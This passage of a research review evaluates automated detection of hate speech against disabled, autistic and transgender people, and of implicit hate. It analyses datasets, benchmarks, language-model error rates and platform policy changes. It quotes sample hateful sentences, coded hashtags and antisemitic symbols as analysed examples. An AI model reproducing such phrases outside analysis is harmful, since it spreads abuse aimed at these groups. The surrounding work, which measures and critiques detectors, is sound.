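*ABLEIST* (2025) finds that, in hiring conversations generated by language models, standard tools such as OpenAI's moderation service miss covert prejudice that combines disability with other aspects of identity. Its own detection method, which uses a version of GPT-5, flags more harm than an earlier method built for covert prejudice. This is an improvement only if people agree with the extra flags, and the result concerns generated conversations, not posts by users.

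### Advocacy mistaken for ableism

One comment in the study stated, in capitals, that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still affects them. Disabled people gave the comment an ableism rating of 1.33, while Llama gave it 6.0 and Claude gave it 6.6. A site that removed everything Claude rated above 6 would have deleted this comment, even though it objected to ableism.

Claude and Llama rated the 25 non-ableist comments as significantly more ableist than disabled people did (averages of 3.62 and 3.21, against 2.23). These averages were still low, and some of the comments were easy to rate because they didn't mention disability. Posts that discuss a slur or describe discrimination are harder, and 25 comments are too few to estimate how often the models get them wrong.

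Disabled people also objected to the reasons that the models gave. In a separate part of the study, 40 disabled people assessed 100 explanations of 25 comments and found many of the explanations vague. Claude attributed the claim that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines to a general misunderstanding of disability, while a disabled participant pointed out that many legally blind people have some sight. Other explanations exaggerated. Gemini called a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious", but a participant thought that people who say this probably don't realise a wheelchair can be permanent. Moderators who relied on Gemini's explanation would punish the commenter for malice, even though the commenter may only have been ignorant.

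Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) reached a more favourable result with GPT-4o (2024) in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*. Disabled participants agreed with the model's annotations of subtle ableism as much as with those by other disabled people. They significantly preferred the model's annotations and praised their consistency and accessible style, but valued the emotional depth of the human ones.

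The instructions to the human annotators may explain part of this preference. Smith and colleagues told them to write in the objective tone of a spell checker, in under 300 characters, without personal examples. Those rules excluded much of what Phutane and colleagues' participants had found lacking in the machine explanations. GPT-4o also wrote the stories that everyone annotated, and the researchers regenerated them until at least two of three pilot readers found ableism in them. The study therefore tests which corrections readers like and doesn't show whether a detector can find ableism among ordinary posts.

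Its participants also disagreed about what was ableist. In one story, a blind woman makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". One-third of participants in the second part of the study labelled that sentence ableist because it treats an everyday task as an achievement, but a majority vote would count it as harmless.

### Language about autistic people

Research on autism shows in more detail what language models mistake for ableism. For *AUTALIC* (2024), Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues collected 2,400 sentences from Reddit by searching for terms such as "autis*" and "ASD", along with the sentences before and after each one. Nine trained students, at least three of them neurodivergent, labelled the sentences in groups of three. Their training included the sentence "At least I am not autistic", where "At least" turns a plain statement into an insult.

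The majority label was "ableist" for 242 sentences, or 10%. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.25, and the majority labels leave out many "ableist" votes. Annotators chose "ableist" 1,023 times in total. Even if all three annotators had chosen it for each of the 242 sentences, that would account for only 726 votes. At least 297 other sentences therefore had a single "ableist" vote that the other two annotators overruled, which is more than the number with an "ableist" majority.

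Rizvi and colleagues tested four language models with fewer than ten billion parameters each. When the prompt asked whether a sentence was "ableist toward autistic people", F1 was 0.10 for Llama 3, 0.19 for Gemma 2, 0.27 for Mistral and 0.57 for DeepSeek. When it asked whether the sentence was "anti-autistic", F1 rose to 0.33 for Gemma 2 and 0.15 for Llama 3. As with toxicity and ableism, the wording of the question changed the result, although these two phrases are supposed to mean the same thing.

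These figures look like averages over the ableist and non-ableist classes, since DeepSeek's labels agreed with people's only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.11). If so, a program that flagged every sentence would score 0.09, about the same as Llama 3. BERT (2018), fine-tuned on the dataset, reached 0.90, but that score needs replication before anyone relies on it. It is hard to reconcile with the low agreement among annotators, and the test set contained only about 48 ableist sentences. Rizvi and colleagues also write in one place that fine-tuning reduced false positives and in another that the false positive rate remained high.

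The false alarms are easier to interpret. Where the annotators had agreed unanimously, Llama 3 labelled as ableist 42 sentences that none of them had. Of these, 29 came from discussions among autistic people, and 34 contained negative words such as "burden" or "harm" that weren't aimed at autistic people. In one, the writer reports an organisation's view that autistic people are "broken" and rejects it in the next sentence. The models received that sentence as context and still flagged the post.

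*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same group, found errors in both directions. The same four model families often flagged "aspie" and "autie", informal words some autistic people use for themselves, even when the writers were plainly describing themselves. But the models did not flag sentences that described autism as a "deficit" or an "illness", even after the researchers gave them 58 examples in which people had labelled such language anti-autistic.

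Flagging "aspie" in a self-description is a mistake under any reasonable rule, but whether the second kind of error counts as one depends on how anti-autistic speech is defined. The annotators had learned to see the medical view of autism, which describes it as a set of deficits to be treated, as a source of prejudice. Many doctors and parents use that vocabulary without contempt, and Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that autistic people themselves disagree about what is anti-autistic. A platform that adopted these labels would forbid some ordinary medical language.

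Both studies used small models from 2024 or earlier, and *Beyond Keywords* asked for explanations of under five words, too short for the models to reason about context. Neither study shows how a large 2026 model given a written policy would perform on the same sentences.

### Anti-transgender hostility that word lists miss

Misgendering means referring to someone by a gender that doesn't match their identity. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) describes it as undermining a person's sense of self. Deadnaming means using a transgender person's name from before their transition. A word list can't catch either, because the words involved are ordinary pronouns and names.

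"He was very good in that film" misgenders the actor if she is a trans woman. A detector can't identify this from the sentence alone. It would need information about who the actor is, and even then the writer might have made an honest mistake. Other languages add difficulties of grammar and culture, since many have no equivalent of the English "they". Sitaram and colleagues developed safeguards for 42 languages and dialects, but these stop an AI system from misgendering people in its own meeting summaries, which is an easier task than detecting deliberate misgendering in a stranger's post.

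Other hostile posts present transgender people as a threat, often by talking about protecting others. Leitner, Morstatter and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok*, point out that "protect women" can imply that trans women aren't women and that other women need protecting from them. Lu and Jurgens (2022), in *The subtle language of exclusion*, studied posts that appear to support women's causes while denying that trans women are women. They built one model to identify the accounts that post such messages and another to detect the messages themselves.

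Some users express the same hostility through coded hashtags. TikTok often returns no results for slurs against transgender people, and Leitner and colleagues found users relying on tags such as #savewomenssports and #ywnbaw, which stands for "You will never be a woman". Other tags, such as #savethetomboys, targeted trans men. Some tags are ambiguous. People use #groomer both to accuse transgender people of preying on children and to advertise dog grooming.

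These hashtags seem to be unreliable evidence that a video is anti-transgender. The researchers chose 300 videos, 200 of which had at least one hashtag from their anti-transgender list. Annotators judged only 52 of the 300 to be anti-transgender. Even if all 52 were among those 200, the other 148 (74%) were not judged anti-transgender.

Coded insults also vary by language. In Tamil, the number 9 is an insult for transgender people, while "sissy" often means "sister". The Irish volunteers who labelled the English part of a dataset of YouTube comments needed this explained to them.

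Functional tests have gaps here too. HateCheck uses the same sentences for every target group, so it has few claims that are specific to transgender people. *GPT-HATECHECK* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write new cases for each group, including sentences such as "Transgender people are mentally ill and need to seek help", which contain no slur. HateBERT, a 2021 encoder trained on abusive language, gave hateful cases an average score of 0.77 on the new test, compared with 0.91 on HateCheck. These averages cover all seven groups, so they don't show how HateBERT did on transgender people. Neither test has a category for misgendering or deadnaming.

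### A dataset with 13 transphobic comments

Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues (2021) present the YouTube dataset in *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments*. They chose videos likely to attract abuse, such as pranks involving transgender people, and recruited annotators who identified as LGBT+ or as allies. More than 20 volunteer annotators for the Tamil comments dropped out, partly because the subject is taboo.

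| Label | English | Tamil | Mixed Tamil and English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophobic | 276 | 723 | 465 |
| Transphobic | 13 | 233 | 184 |
| Neither | 4,657 | 3,205 | 5,385 |
| Total | 4,946 | 4,161 | 6,034 |

Only 13 of the 4,946 English comments in Chakravarthi and colleagues' YouTube dataset are transphobic. The researchers suspect that YouTube had already deleted many such comments automatically. If so, the hostile comments in the dataset are mostly ones that YouTube's system missed, which makes them a poor sample of the hostility that people write.

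The best English classifier had an accuracy of 94.4%, but a program that labelled every comment "neither" would get 94.2%. The highest macro-averaged F1, which counts the three classes (homophobic, transphobic and neither) equally, was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for that program. The 0.46 came from a support vector machine using features from BERT (2018). Its other published averages imply that its F1 scores for homophobic and transphobic comments add up to only about 0.43, so its score for transphobic comments could be anywhere from zero to 0.43. Each test portion had only two or three transphobic comments, so one lucky guess would change that score a lot.

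The Tamil and mixed-language parts contain enough transphobic comments for a rough measurement, but the English part has too few to show whether a detector finds hostility towards transgender people. Merging the homophobic and transphobic classes would give a more stable score, but the 276 homophobic comments would determine almost all of it.

### Language models on anti-transgender posts

Leitner and colleagues tested Llama 3 (2024) on their 300 TikTok videos, giving it a transcript of each video's speech and its written description. Two transgender or non-binary annotators had sorted the videos into 52 anti-trans, 160 pro-trans and 88 neutral. One labelled all 300 and the other checked 50, with agreement between them at a kappa of 0.64. The researchers then gave the model labelled examples similar to each video, and finally added definitions from their own classification of anti-trans and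 pro-trans content.

| What Llama 3 received | Anti-trans precision | Anti-trans recall | Anti-trans F1 | Pro-trans F1 | Neutral F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 43% | 62% | 51% | 42% | 49% |
| Prompt and examples | 39% | 58% | 47% | 70% | 58% |
| Prompt, examples and definitions | 37% | 67% | 48% | 83% | 56% |

Adding examples and definitions raised the share of pro-trans videos that the model found from 28% to 76%. With the prompt alone, it had especially missed videos in which transgender people simply enjoyed their lives. For anti-trans videos, recall rose from 62% to 67%, or about three more videos, and precision fell. Nearly two-thirds of the videos that the final version flagged as anti-trans weren't anti-trans.

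The labels may have contributed to these false alarms. Leitner and colleagues counted a video as neutral only if it had nothing to do with transgender people, so they would have to label a factual report on a sports federation's eligibility rules pro-trans or anti-trans. The model also had no access to the videos' images, which can reverse the meaning of what someone says.

*Leveraging Large Language Models in Detecting Anti-LGBTQIA+ User-generated Texts* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models from 2024 on 4,299 comments, of which 1,256 were hostile to LGBTQIA+ people. It reports F1 scores from 0.78 to 0.87, which it describes as macro-averages. But for every model, the reported average recall equals the accuracy, which happens when the average weights each class by its size. The scores therefore mainly reflect the 3,043 harmless comments.

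Accuracy and the false positive rate determine recall for the hostile comments, because accuracy is the average of the two classes' recall, weighted by class size. Precision and F1 can then be calculated using the class sizes. The first column below and the false positive rate are from the paper, and the other columns are recalculated. The recalculated values match the paper's average precision for all five models to within rounding.

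| Model | Reported F1 | False positive rate | Recall, hostile | Precision, hostile | F1, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 16% | 93% | 71% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 17% | 94% | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 21% | 95% | 65% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 24% | 97% | 62% | 76% |
| o1-mini | 78% | 28% | 90% | 57% | 69% |

All five models caught at least 90% of the hostile comments, and their main error was flagging harmless ones. GPT-4o missed 3% of the hostile comments but flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. This differs from the earlier view that detectors overlook hate against minorities, and it means that users who discuss gender and sexuality would suffer much of the harm.

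The result provides little evidence about transgender people specifically. The most common slur in the hostile comments, one for gay men, appears 418 times, and the only anti-transgender slur among the 30 most frequent words appears 35 times. Nguyen and colleagues don't score hostility to transgender people separately. "Trans" appears 48 times in the roughly 576 comments that DeepSeek-V3 misclassified, but without knowing how often it appears in the other comments, we can't tell whether the word made errors more likely.

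There is even less evidence on 2026 models. In Wang and Song's HateCheck test, none of the four models missed significantly more hate against transgender people than against other groups. That is encouraging for direct insults in short sentences, but it does not show how current models handle misgendering, coded hashtags or claims about protecting women in real posts.

### When a platform changes its rules

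A detector's error rate can also change when a platform rewrites its rules. In January 2025, Meta revised its hateful conduct policy. Meta still banned calling people mentally ill because of a protected characteristic, but added an exception for gender and sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. It also allowed people to argue for limiting teaching, police and military jobs by gender, so the post about keeping men out of nursery schools would be allowed.

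Jin and colleagues' test labels the sentence about transgender people being mentally ill as hateful, so a detector that flags it is correct on that benchmark but wrong under Meta's revised policy. Chakravarthi and colleagues' dataset labels a comment attributing being transgender to a genetic disorder as transphobic. Meta's exception for claims of abnormality would probably cover that comment too.

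Suppose a test set contains 200 posts that were hateful under the old rule, and 60 of them only allege mental illness. A detector flags 180 of the 200, including 54 of those 60, along with 20 harmless posts. Its precision and recall are both 90%. Under the new rule, the 60 posts no longer count as hateful, so the detector has caught 126 of 140 hateful posts. Recall is still 90%, but precision drops to 63% (126 of 200 flagged posts) because the rule changed, with the same detector and posts.

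The exception also complicates tests that swap one group for another in the same sentence. Researchers usually treat a changed result as a sign of bias, but under Meta's rule a detector should remove the claim that Muslims are mentally ill and leave up the same claim about transgender people.

Twitter banned targeted misgendering and deadnaming in 2018, then removed the ban from its written policy in April 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. In early 2024 the company, by then called X, introduced a weaker rule, under which it would reduce the visibility of such posts only where local law required it and only after hearing from the person targeted. No detector can apply that rule from the text alone, because whether a post breaks it depends on whether the target complains. The tweets in HateDay date from September 2022, when the old ban was still in force, so a label based on Twitter's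 policy at the time could be wrong under the later one.

In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, defended the company's changes by arguing that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress, and that complicated rules had led to too many wrongful removals. The tests above give some support to his point about wrongful removals. If 30% to 40% of what a detector flags is harmless, a broad rule enforced automatically will silence many people, including transgender people talking about their own lives. Parliaments and courts are still arguing over sport, prisons and medical treatment for minors, so banning one side's usual vocabulary can look like taking sides.

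Critics answer that the exception isn't about those disputes, since someone can oppose a sports rule without calling anyone mentally ill. The World Health Organization no longer classes being transgender as a mental disorder. The exception also removes a protection from two kinds of group while others keep it. Chakravarthi and colleagues point to research linking online abuse to severe mental health problems among LGBT+ people, some of whom go online because they have nowhere else to find support.

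Leitner and colleagues also report that hostile accounts on TikTok mostly engage with transgender people and their supporters rather than each other, which would make much of the hostility personal and not just part of a general debate. The evidence for this is weak because it depends on labels from their final version of Llama 3, whose anti-trans flags were wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

In April 2025, the Oversight Board considered two videos that misgendered identifiable transgender people, one in a women's bathroom and one at a sports event. A majority saw the videos as part of a public debate and upheld Meta's decision to leave them up. The Board also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy.

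Dataset makers can limit the damage from such changes by recording the kind of hostility in a post as well as whether the post is hateful. Chakravarthi and colleagues label threats separately from insults, and a threat to kill transgender people violates all of these policies. Their dataset includes 142 threats against transgender people in the Tamil and mixed-language comments and two in the English comments.

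## Hate expressed without slurs or insults

Implicit hate, such as a backhanded compliment about disabled people or a coded hashtag about transgender people, is recognisable only if the reader works out what the writer means. Detectors miss a lot of it, but a model told to look for hidden meanings may flag harmless posts. Readers also disagree about how to label many of the texts researchers use to test detectors on implicit hate, so part of the measured failure comes from the labels.

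### Forms of implicit hate

Recognizing each form of implicit hate requires a different inference. Most of the examples below come from *Implicitly Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021), and the bracket symbol comes from *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021). The question about the till is invented.

| Form | Example | What the reader has to work out |
|---|---|---|
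| Stereotype | "Men should drive and women should cook." | The writer thinks women belong in the kitchen |
| Dehumanising comparison | "How come bunches of gay people mushroom out of the ground these years?" | Fungus mushrooms, so the writer is likening people to an unwanted growth |
| Irony | "It's always fun watching sports with a woman in the room." | The writer means the opposite and believes that women don't understand sport |
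| Coded term | (((they))) | Triple brackets are an antisemitic symbol, so "they" are Jews |
| Insinuation by question | "Has anyone checked the till since the Roma family came in?" | The writer isn't asking for information but suggesting that the family steals |

A stereotype can sound like praise. "Jews are good at making money" contains no negative word, so a detector that looks for a hostile tone will miss it. Stereotypes are also specific to particular groups, so few people would object to "Women are good at making money". Wiegand and colleagues expect accusations of crime to be easier to detect, because a verb such as "steal" is hostile whichever group is accused.

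### One remark, step by step

"A Roma family has moved in next door, so count your spoons" is literally news followed by advice, and the word "so" makes the news a reason for the advice. People count their spoons if they suspect a theft, so the advice makes sense only if the new neighbours are likely to steal. The writer says only that they are Roma. The reader has to supply the belief that Roma steal, and arrives at the implied claim that this family will steal because it is Roma.

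The sentence would also work if the new neighbour were a convicted burglar, though it would no longer attack an identity group, and it would puzzle most readers if the family were Norwegian. To recognise the hate, a detector has to encode the stereotype and detect that the advice depends on it. A detector that flagged every mention of "Roma" would also label the sentence correctly, but it would wrongly flag "A Roma family has moved in next door, so let's take them a cake."

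In longer posts, the hostile conclusion may depend on a whole argument. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) gives an example that starts from a widely shared belief, "Groups that increase crime harm the community", then claims that a particular group increases crime in the writer's town. The reader supplies the rule that harmful things need controlling and concludes that the group should be expelled. The researchers extracted hostile conclusions from real posts and had language models work backwards to reasonable-sounding arguments for them, producing 4,745 texts about 28 groups. Encoders, general language models and guard models all detected fewer of these texts than of the openly hostile versions. Detection improved when the researchers also supplied the missing steps of the argument.

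However, Su and colleagues filtered the texts to comply with platform policies, so a detector that applies such a policy literally may be right not to flag them. The benchmark tests whether a detector recognises a hostile purpose, which many platforms don't ban by itself.

### Why existing datasets teach shortcuts

Most abuse in large random samples is explicit. Wiegand and colleagues put the share at 76% in the Founta dataset. They don't know whether people write more explicit abuse or annotators notice it more easily. Datasets with more implicit abuse tend to come from topic searches, and these searches create misleading clues, such as the football tweets in Talat and Hovy's dataset.

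To find out what implicit abuse these datasets contain, the researchers read 500 posts from each of five datasets. Annotators had labelled all of these posts abusive, but none contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. About 15% accused a group of crimes or other wrongdoing, 12% expressed other stereotypes and 9% were jokes. Dehumanisation, rhetorical questions and sarcasm each made up less than 2%, so a detector has few examples of them to learn from. Another 14.5% were explicit abuse that the lexicon had missed.

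One of the five, Social Bias Frames (2020), combines several older datasets with posts from a white supremacist forum and jokes from Reddit. Jokes made up 41% of a sample of its implicit abuse. Most of them are a question followed by a short answer, and more than 80% of the posts in this format are abusive. A detector can therefore do well by recognising the format, even if it can't interpret the joke. Group names are also clues, since 94% of the posts that mention Jews and 88% of those that mention Muslims are abusive. Deleting the names would not solve the problem, because a detector could still use "ISIS" as a sign that a post is about Muslims.

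Wiegand and colleagues recommend building a smaller dataset for each form of implicit abuse, with harmless examples that closely resemble the abusive ones. Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer later did this in *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*. Their dataset includes abusive sentences such as "Muslims contaminate our planet" and harmless ones such as "Muslims despise terrorism". Both name the group and contain a negative verb, so neither feature distinguishes the abusive sentence from the harmless one.

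The 2021 paper also suggests extracting abusive clauses from posts that quote them and using the clauses alone as training examples. In a sample of 50 tweets containing "homosexuality is unnatural", 76% reported the claim and opposed it. Extracting the clause from these tweets would provide more examples of abuse, but a detector trained this way would need another way to recognise that the full tweets were objections.

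### Latent Hatred: tweets from hate groups

For Latent Hatred, ElSherief and colleagues collected 4.7 million tweets that prominent American hate groups posted between 2015 and 2017. They selected tweets containing words typical of each group's ideology, then removed explicit material with a classifier called HateSonar and two lists of offensive words. Three crowd workers labelled each remaining tweet. By majority vote, they labelled 933 tweets explicit hate, 4,909 implicit hate and 13,291 not hateful.

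Three trained research assistants then sorted the implicit tweets into six categories, including irony, stereotypes and white grievance, which presents white people as the real victims of racism. Three categories had few examples, so the researchers added tweets that a BERT model had assigned to those categories, along with posts from two other datasets. Annotators also wrote whom each tweet attacked and what it implied.

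The table shows how well detectors separated implicit hate from harmless tweets in 2021.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateSonar | 39.9% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| Perspective API | 50.1% | 61.3% | 55.2% |
| Support vector machine | 61.4% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| BERT | 72.1% | 66.0% | 68.9% |
| BERT, with extra paraphrased training data | 67.8% | 73.2% | 70.4% |

These figures and the published accuracies imply that about 36% of the test tweets were hateful. A program that flagged every tweet would therefore have an F1 of 53%, only two points below Perspective's. HateSonar was probably at a disadvantage because the researchers had already used it to remove tweets it classified as offensive.

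The best BERT model missed 36% of tweets that incited violence or celebrated hate groups and 30% of those expressing white grievance, but only 12% of claims of inferiority, 9% of irony and 6% of threats. The researchers had enlarged the last three categories, partly with tweets that BERT had picked out, so those low miss rates may exaggerate how well BERT recognises irony or veiled threats. Among 100 missed tweets, 15 contained coded symbols and 25 depended on how the writer framed a person or group, as in the headline "three Muslims convicted".

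### ToxiGen: hostile statements written by GPT-3

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 (2020) to write its examples by giving it sets of hostile or harmless sentences about one of 13 groups and having it continue with similar ones. This produced 274,186 statements, half from hostile prompts and half from harmless ones, and 98% of them contained no swear word or slur. For about 14,000 of the statements, the researchers steered GPT-3 towards wording that HateBERT (2021) would misclassify.

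Most of these statements got their labels from their prompts, not from people, so anything GPT-3 wrote after hostile examples counts as toxic. When people checked a sample of statements produced without steering, they agreed with 95% of the harmless labels but 68% of the toxic ones. With steering, they agreed with 40% of the toxic labels. Each toxic figure comes from about 62 statements, but they suggest that roughly a third of the half labelled toxic is mislabelled.

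Fine-tuning on ToxiGen, whose statements were written by GPT-3, raised HateBERT's AUC from 0.57 to 0.96 on other ToxiGen statements, but only from 0.60 to 0.67 on Latent Hatred, whose statements were written by people. For a version of RoBERTa, AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.93 on ToxiGen and from 0.57 to 0.66 on Latent Hatred. The detectors apparently learned more about how GPT-3 writes hostile statements than about how people do.

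ToxiGen's labels also make later results harder to interpret. *ImpScore* (2024) measured how indirect a sentence is and found that GPT-4 Turbo (2023), Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and OpenAI's moderation service caught fewer of ToxiGen's toxic statements as the statements became more indirect. But the statements that seem least hostile are also the most likely to be wrongly labeled toxic, so some of these apparent misses may have been correct. Detection also declined on the Dynamically Generated dataset, which is stronger evidence that these systems miss indirect hate because people wrote and checked its examples.

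### Adding background knowledge

In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) used a language model to supply knowledge that a small detector lacks. Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) wrote a short paragraph about each tweet in the Latent Hatred dataset, explaining names, events and any sarcasm. An encoder converted the tweet and the paragraph into separate lists of numbers, and a small classifier learned from both.

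| Method | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|
| Tweet only | 72% |
| Tweet and Wikipedia summaries | 70% |
| Tweet and ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge | 74% |
| Tweet and background from Gemini | 75% |
| Gemini's own yes-or-no verdict | 70% |

Gemini's background added three points, but the older database had already added two. Some of the gain may also have come from Gemini's judgement of the tweets instead of its knowledge. The prompt didn't mention hate speech, yet Gemini wrote of one tweet that such rhetoric often serves to "promote fear and incite violence against minority groups". The classifier could learn to rely on remarks like that.

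The background paragraphs sometimes made detection worse. The new classifier missed 158 hateful tweets that the old one had caught, often short, explicit ones. The paragraphs were on average more than four times as long as the tweets, so a calm explanation of communism or Christianity may have made a one-line threat harder to detect.

### Sorting posts by what they require

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) argues that detectors need different kinds of help with different posts. Its system, FAID, first sorts posts into three categories. Shallow posts have an obvious meaning, and a BERT model labels them directly. Targeted posts allude to a particular group or event, so GPT-4 (2023) writes an explanation and a BERT model classifies the post and explanation together. Context-dependent posts, such as "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", could be sincere or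 sarcastic. For these, GPT-4 infers the missing situation using a written guide, which the system revises after mistakes on training examples.

The table shows F1 scores on hateful posts. DuPL is a competing system in which GPT-4 searches a post for possible hateful elements and generates arguments about each.

| Detector | Latent Hatred | Social Bias Frames |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (2021) | 63.4% | 68.0% |
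| Llama 3 (2024) alone | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4 (2023) alone | 66.1% | 76.0% |
| DuPL with GPT-4 | 74.0% | 81.3% |
| FAID with Llama 3 8B | 64.0% | 69.0% |
| FAID with DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 64.7% | 78.7% |
| FAID with Gemini 2.5 (2025) | 63.9% | 73.8% |
| FAID with GPT-4 | 71.5% | 82.4% |

Both systems improved on GPT-4 alone, and DuPL did better than FAID on Latent Hatred. FAID is faster because it doesn't use a language model for shallow posts. On Social Bias Frames, it took 1.8 seconds per post, compared with 6.4 for DuPL. But when Wang and colleagues used the GPT-4 guide for the shallow posts in Latent Hatred, accuracy on those posts rose from 64% to 71%.

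FAID's method for targeted posts also has an advantage that a platform wouldn't have, because its BERT model trains on the test posts before classifying them. This training uses labels predicted by an earlier version of the model, not the correct answers. A platform has to classify new posts as they arrive.

### Asking a model to explain the implied claim

Language models can also reason about a post before labelling it. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives the example "He's one of those people". A model would first identify the group that "those people" refers to and the suggestion that its members are undesirable, then label the post. The review concludes that this improves performance on subtle cases.

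Models' explanations of implicit hate are often incomplete. In *ToxiREX* (2026), GPT-4o (2024) had to identify the toxic claims that comments implied and describe them in a fixed format. Its answer matched a human reading in 23 of 47 cases, and in 14 it found no implied claim. In many of the other cases, its free-text description was right but it filled in the format incorrectly, so it understood the comment in more than 23 cases. *HateXScore* (2026) finds that the quality of explanations varies more between models for implicit hate than for explicit hate.

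Coded terms are easier to interpret when other words in the post show the writer's attitude. According to *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025), GPT-4 recognised semi-coded terms for Muslims. It described "mohammedan" as outdated and possibly disrespectful in one post, but as negative in another that also contained "wretches". Most posts in that study included openly abusive language, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 handles a coded term in an otherwise polite sentence.

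Tests of reasoning models need to check that the model reasoned. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) describes asking GPT-5 (2025) for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the comment "Stop confusing liberals with facts" was toxic. The response contained no reasoning, even though the researchers had turned reasoning on. The models with scores in this section date from 2025 or earlier, and the four 2026 models that did so well on HateCheck were tested there mostly on direct hostility, so neither set of results is a good guide to how the strongest current models handle implicit hate.

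### Finding hate that isn't there

A model trained to detect hidden hostility can misclassify any mention of a group as an attack. ElSherief and colleagues found that their BERT models flagged too many tweets containing words such as "Jew" and "Black" and associated white grievance with any discussion of diversity.

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) found the same fault in two 2023 language models, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral's recall on Latent Hatred exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 points, depending on the prompt, so it flagged far more tweets than the dataset labels hateful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision and recall were more balanced. False alarms tended to come from text that mentioned a group together with a sensitive subject, such as the news headline "vandals target black women Maryland home". The models made fewer such mistakes on ToxiGen, where the harmless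 statements rarely combine the two.

Changing the prompt helped in some cases, but no prompt worked best for every model. Llama 2 was most balanced when it was prompted to explain its verdict. Raising the threshold would have helped little, because the models were often confident when wrong. On Latent Hatred, even the best measure of confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

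Background knowledge can cause false alarms too. Brook and Markov's classifier flagged 187 harmless tweets that it had not flagged before it received Gemini's paragraphs. In one, the writer warned that becoming a "groyper", a member of an American far-right movement, ruins people's lives. Gemini correctly explained that groypers hold white supremacist views, and the classifier then labelled the warning hateful.

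When hate is rare, prompting a model to look for hidden hate can add far more false positives than correct detections. Suppose a forum has 10,000 harmless posts that mention Muslims and 50 that are implicitly hostile to them, and the new prompt raises recall from 60% to 80% and the false positive rate from 2% to 10%. The model catches 40 hostile posts instead of 30, but it flags 1,000 harmless ones instead of 200. Muslims probably wrote many of those harmless posts. GPT-5.1's low precision on random tweets was measured with a prompt of this kind.

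### Disputed labels and missing conversations

Some apparent detector failures are disagreements about the label. The three crowd workers for Latent Hatred all agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets. When the research assistants reread the 4,909 tweets that a majority had labeled implicit hate, they judged 756 (15%) not hateful.

Those 756 tweets seem to have kept their original label in the data for the main test, because the version that Brook and Markov used has about 7,100 tweets labelled as implicit hate, which matches the original 4,909 plus the 2,193 added later. If they did, a detector that agreed with the research assistants about every tweet would have a measured recall of about 89%. BERT's recall was 66%, so these labels could account for at most about 11 of the 34 percentage points it lost. The research assistants didn't recheck the tweets labelled harmless, so there is no similar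 estimate for false alarms.

Other labels are also questionable. Brook and Markov point to a tweet that apparently links to a news story about Israeli Jews moving to Berlin, which the dataset labels as a hateful stereotype. A hate group may well have shared the story with hostile intent, but a newspaper could post the same words as news, and a detector that receives only the text can't know who posted them.

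Posts also lose their meaning when dataset makers remove them from a conversation. Wiegand and colleagues couldn't tell why 24% of the posts in their sample had been labelled abusive. Some were only a word or two, such as "Ouch!", and many depended on a missing link or image. In an earlier study described by Brook and Markov, annotators relabelled tweets from the Founta dataset after seeing the surrounding conversation, and the share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. Those figures cover all abuse, not just implicit hate, but the drop suggests that people who lack context also see hostility that isn't there.

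Giving a detector the surrounding conversation doesn't always help. In the same study, detection got worse when the researchers added earlier posts to the input, but in other experiments F1 rose by up to six points. These tests used detectors from 2023 or earlier, which may have been less able than current language models to find the relevant part of a long exchange.

Some posts have no single correct label without the surrounding conversation. Wang and colleagues list "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" as hate that FAID missed, because it can allude to the persecution of minorities. But a parent could also write it to a child leaving for summer camp. FAID inferred a harmless context, and nothing in the text rules that out.

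*Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) argues that people are bound to disagree about whether implicit remarks are hate speech, and recommends asking annotators questions whose answers depend less on their opinions. For the remark about the spoons, annotators could record whether the writer presents Roma as thieves. Each platform could then decide whether its rules forbid that.

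## Reclaimed slurs mistaken for hate

A detector that relies on vocabulary mistakes reclaimed slurs for hate because the words are offensive even though the speaker isn't hostile. It also misses implicit hate, which contains no offensive words. Recent models do much better than older ones on short test sentences, but their accuracy on real posts is hard to establish, partly because members of the same community often disagree about whether a use is reclaimed.

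### How the speaker changes the meaning

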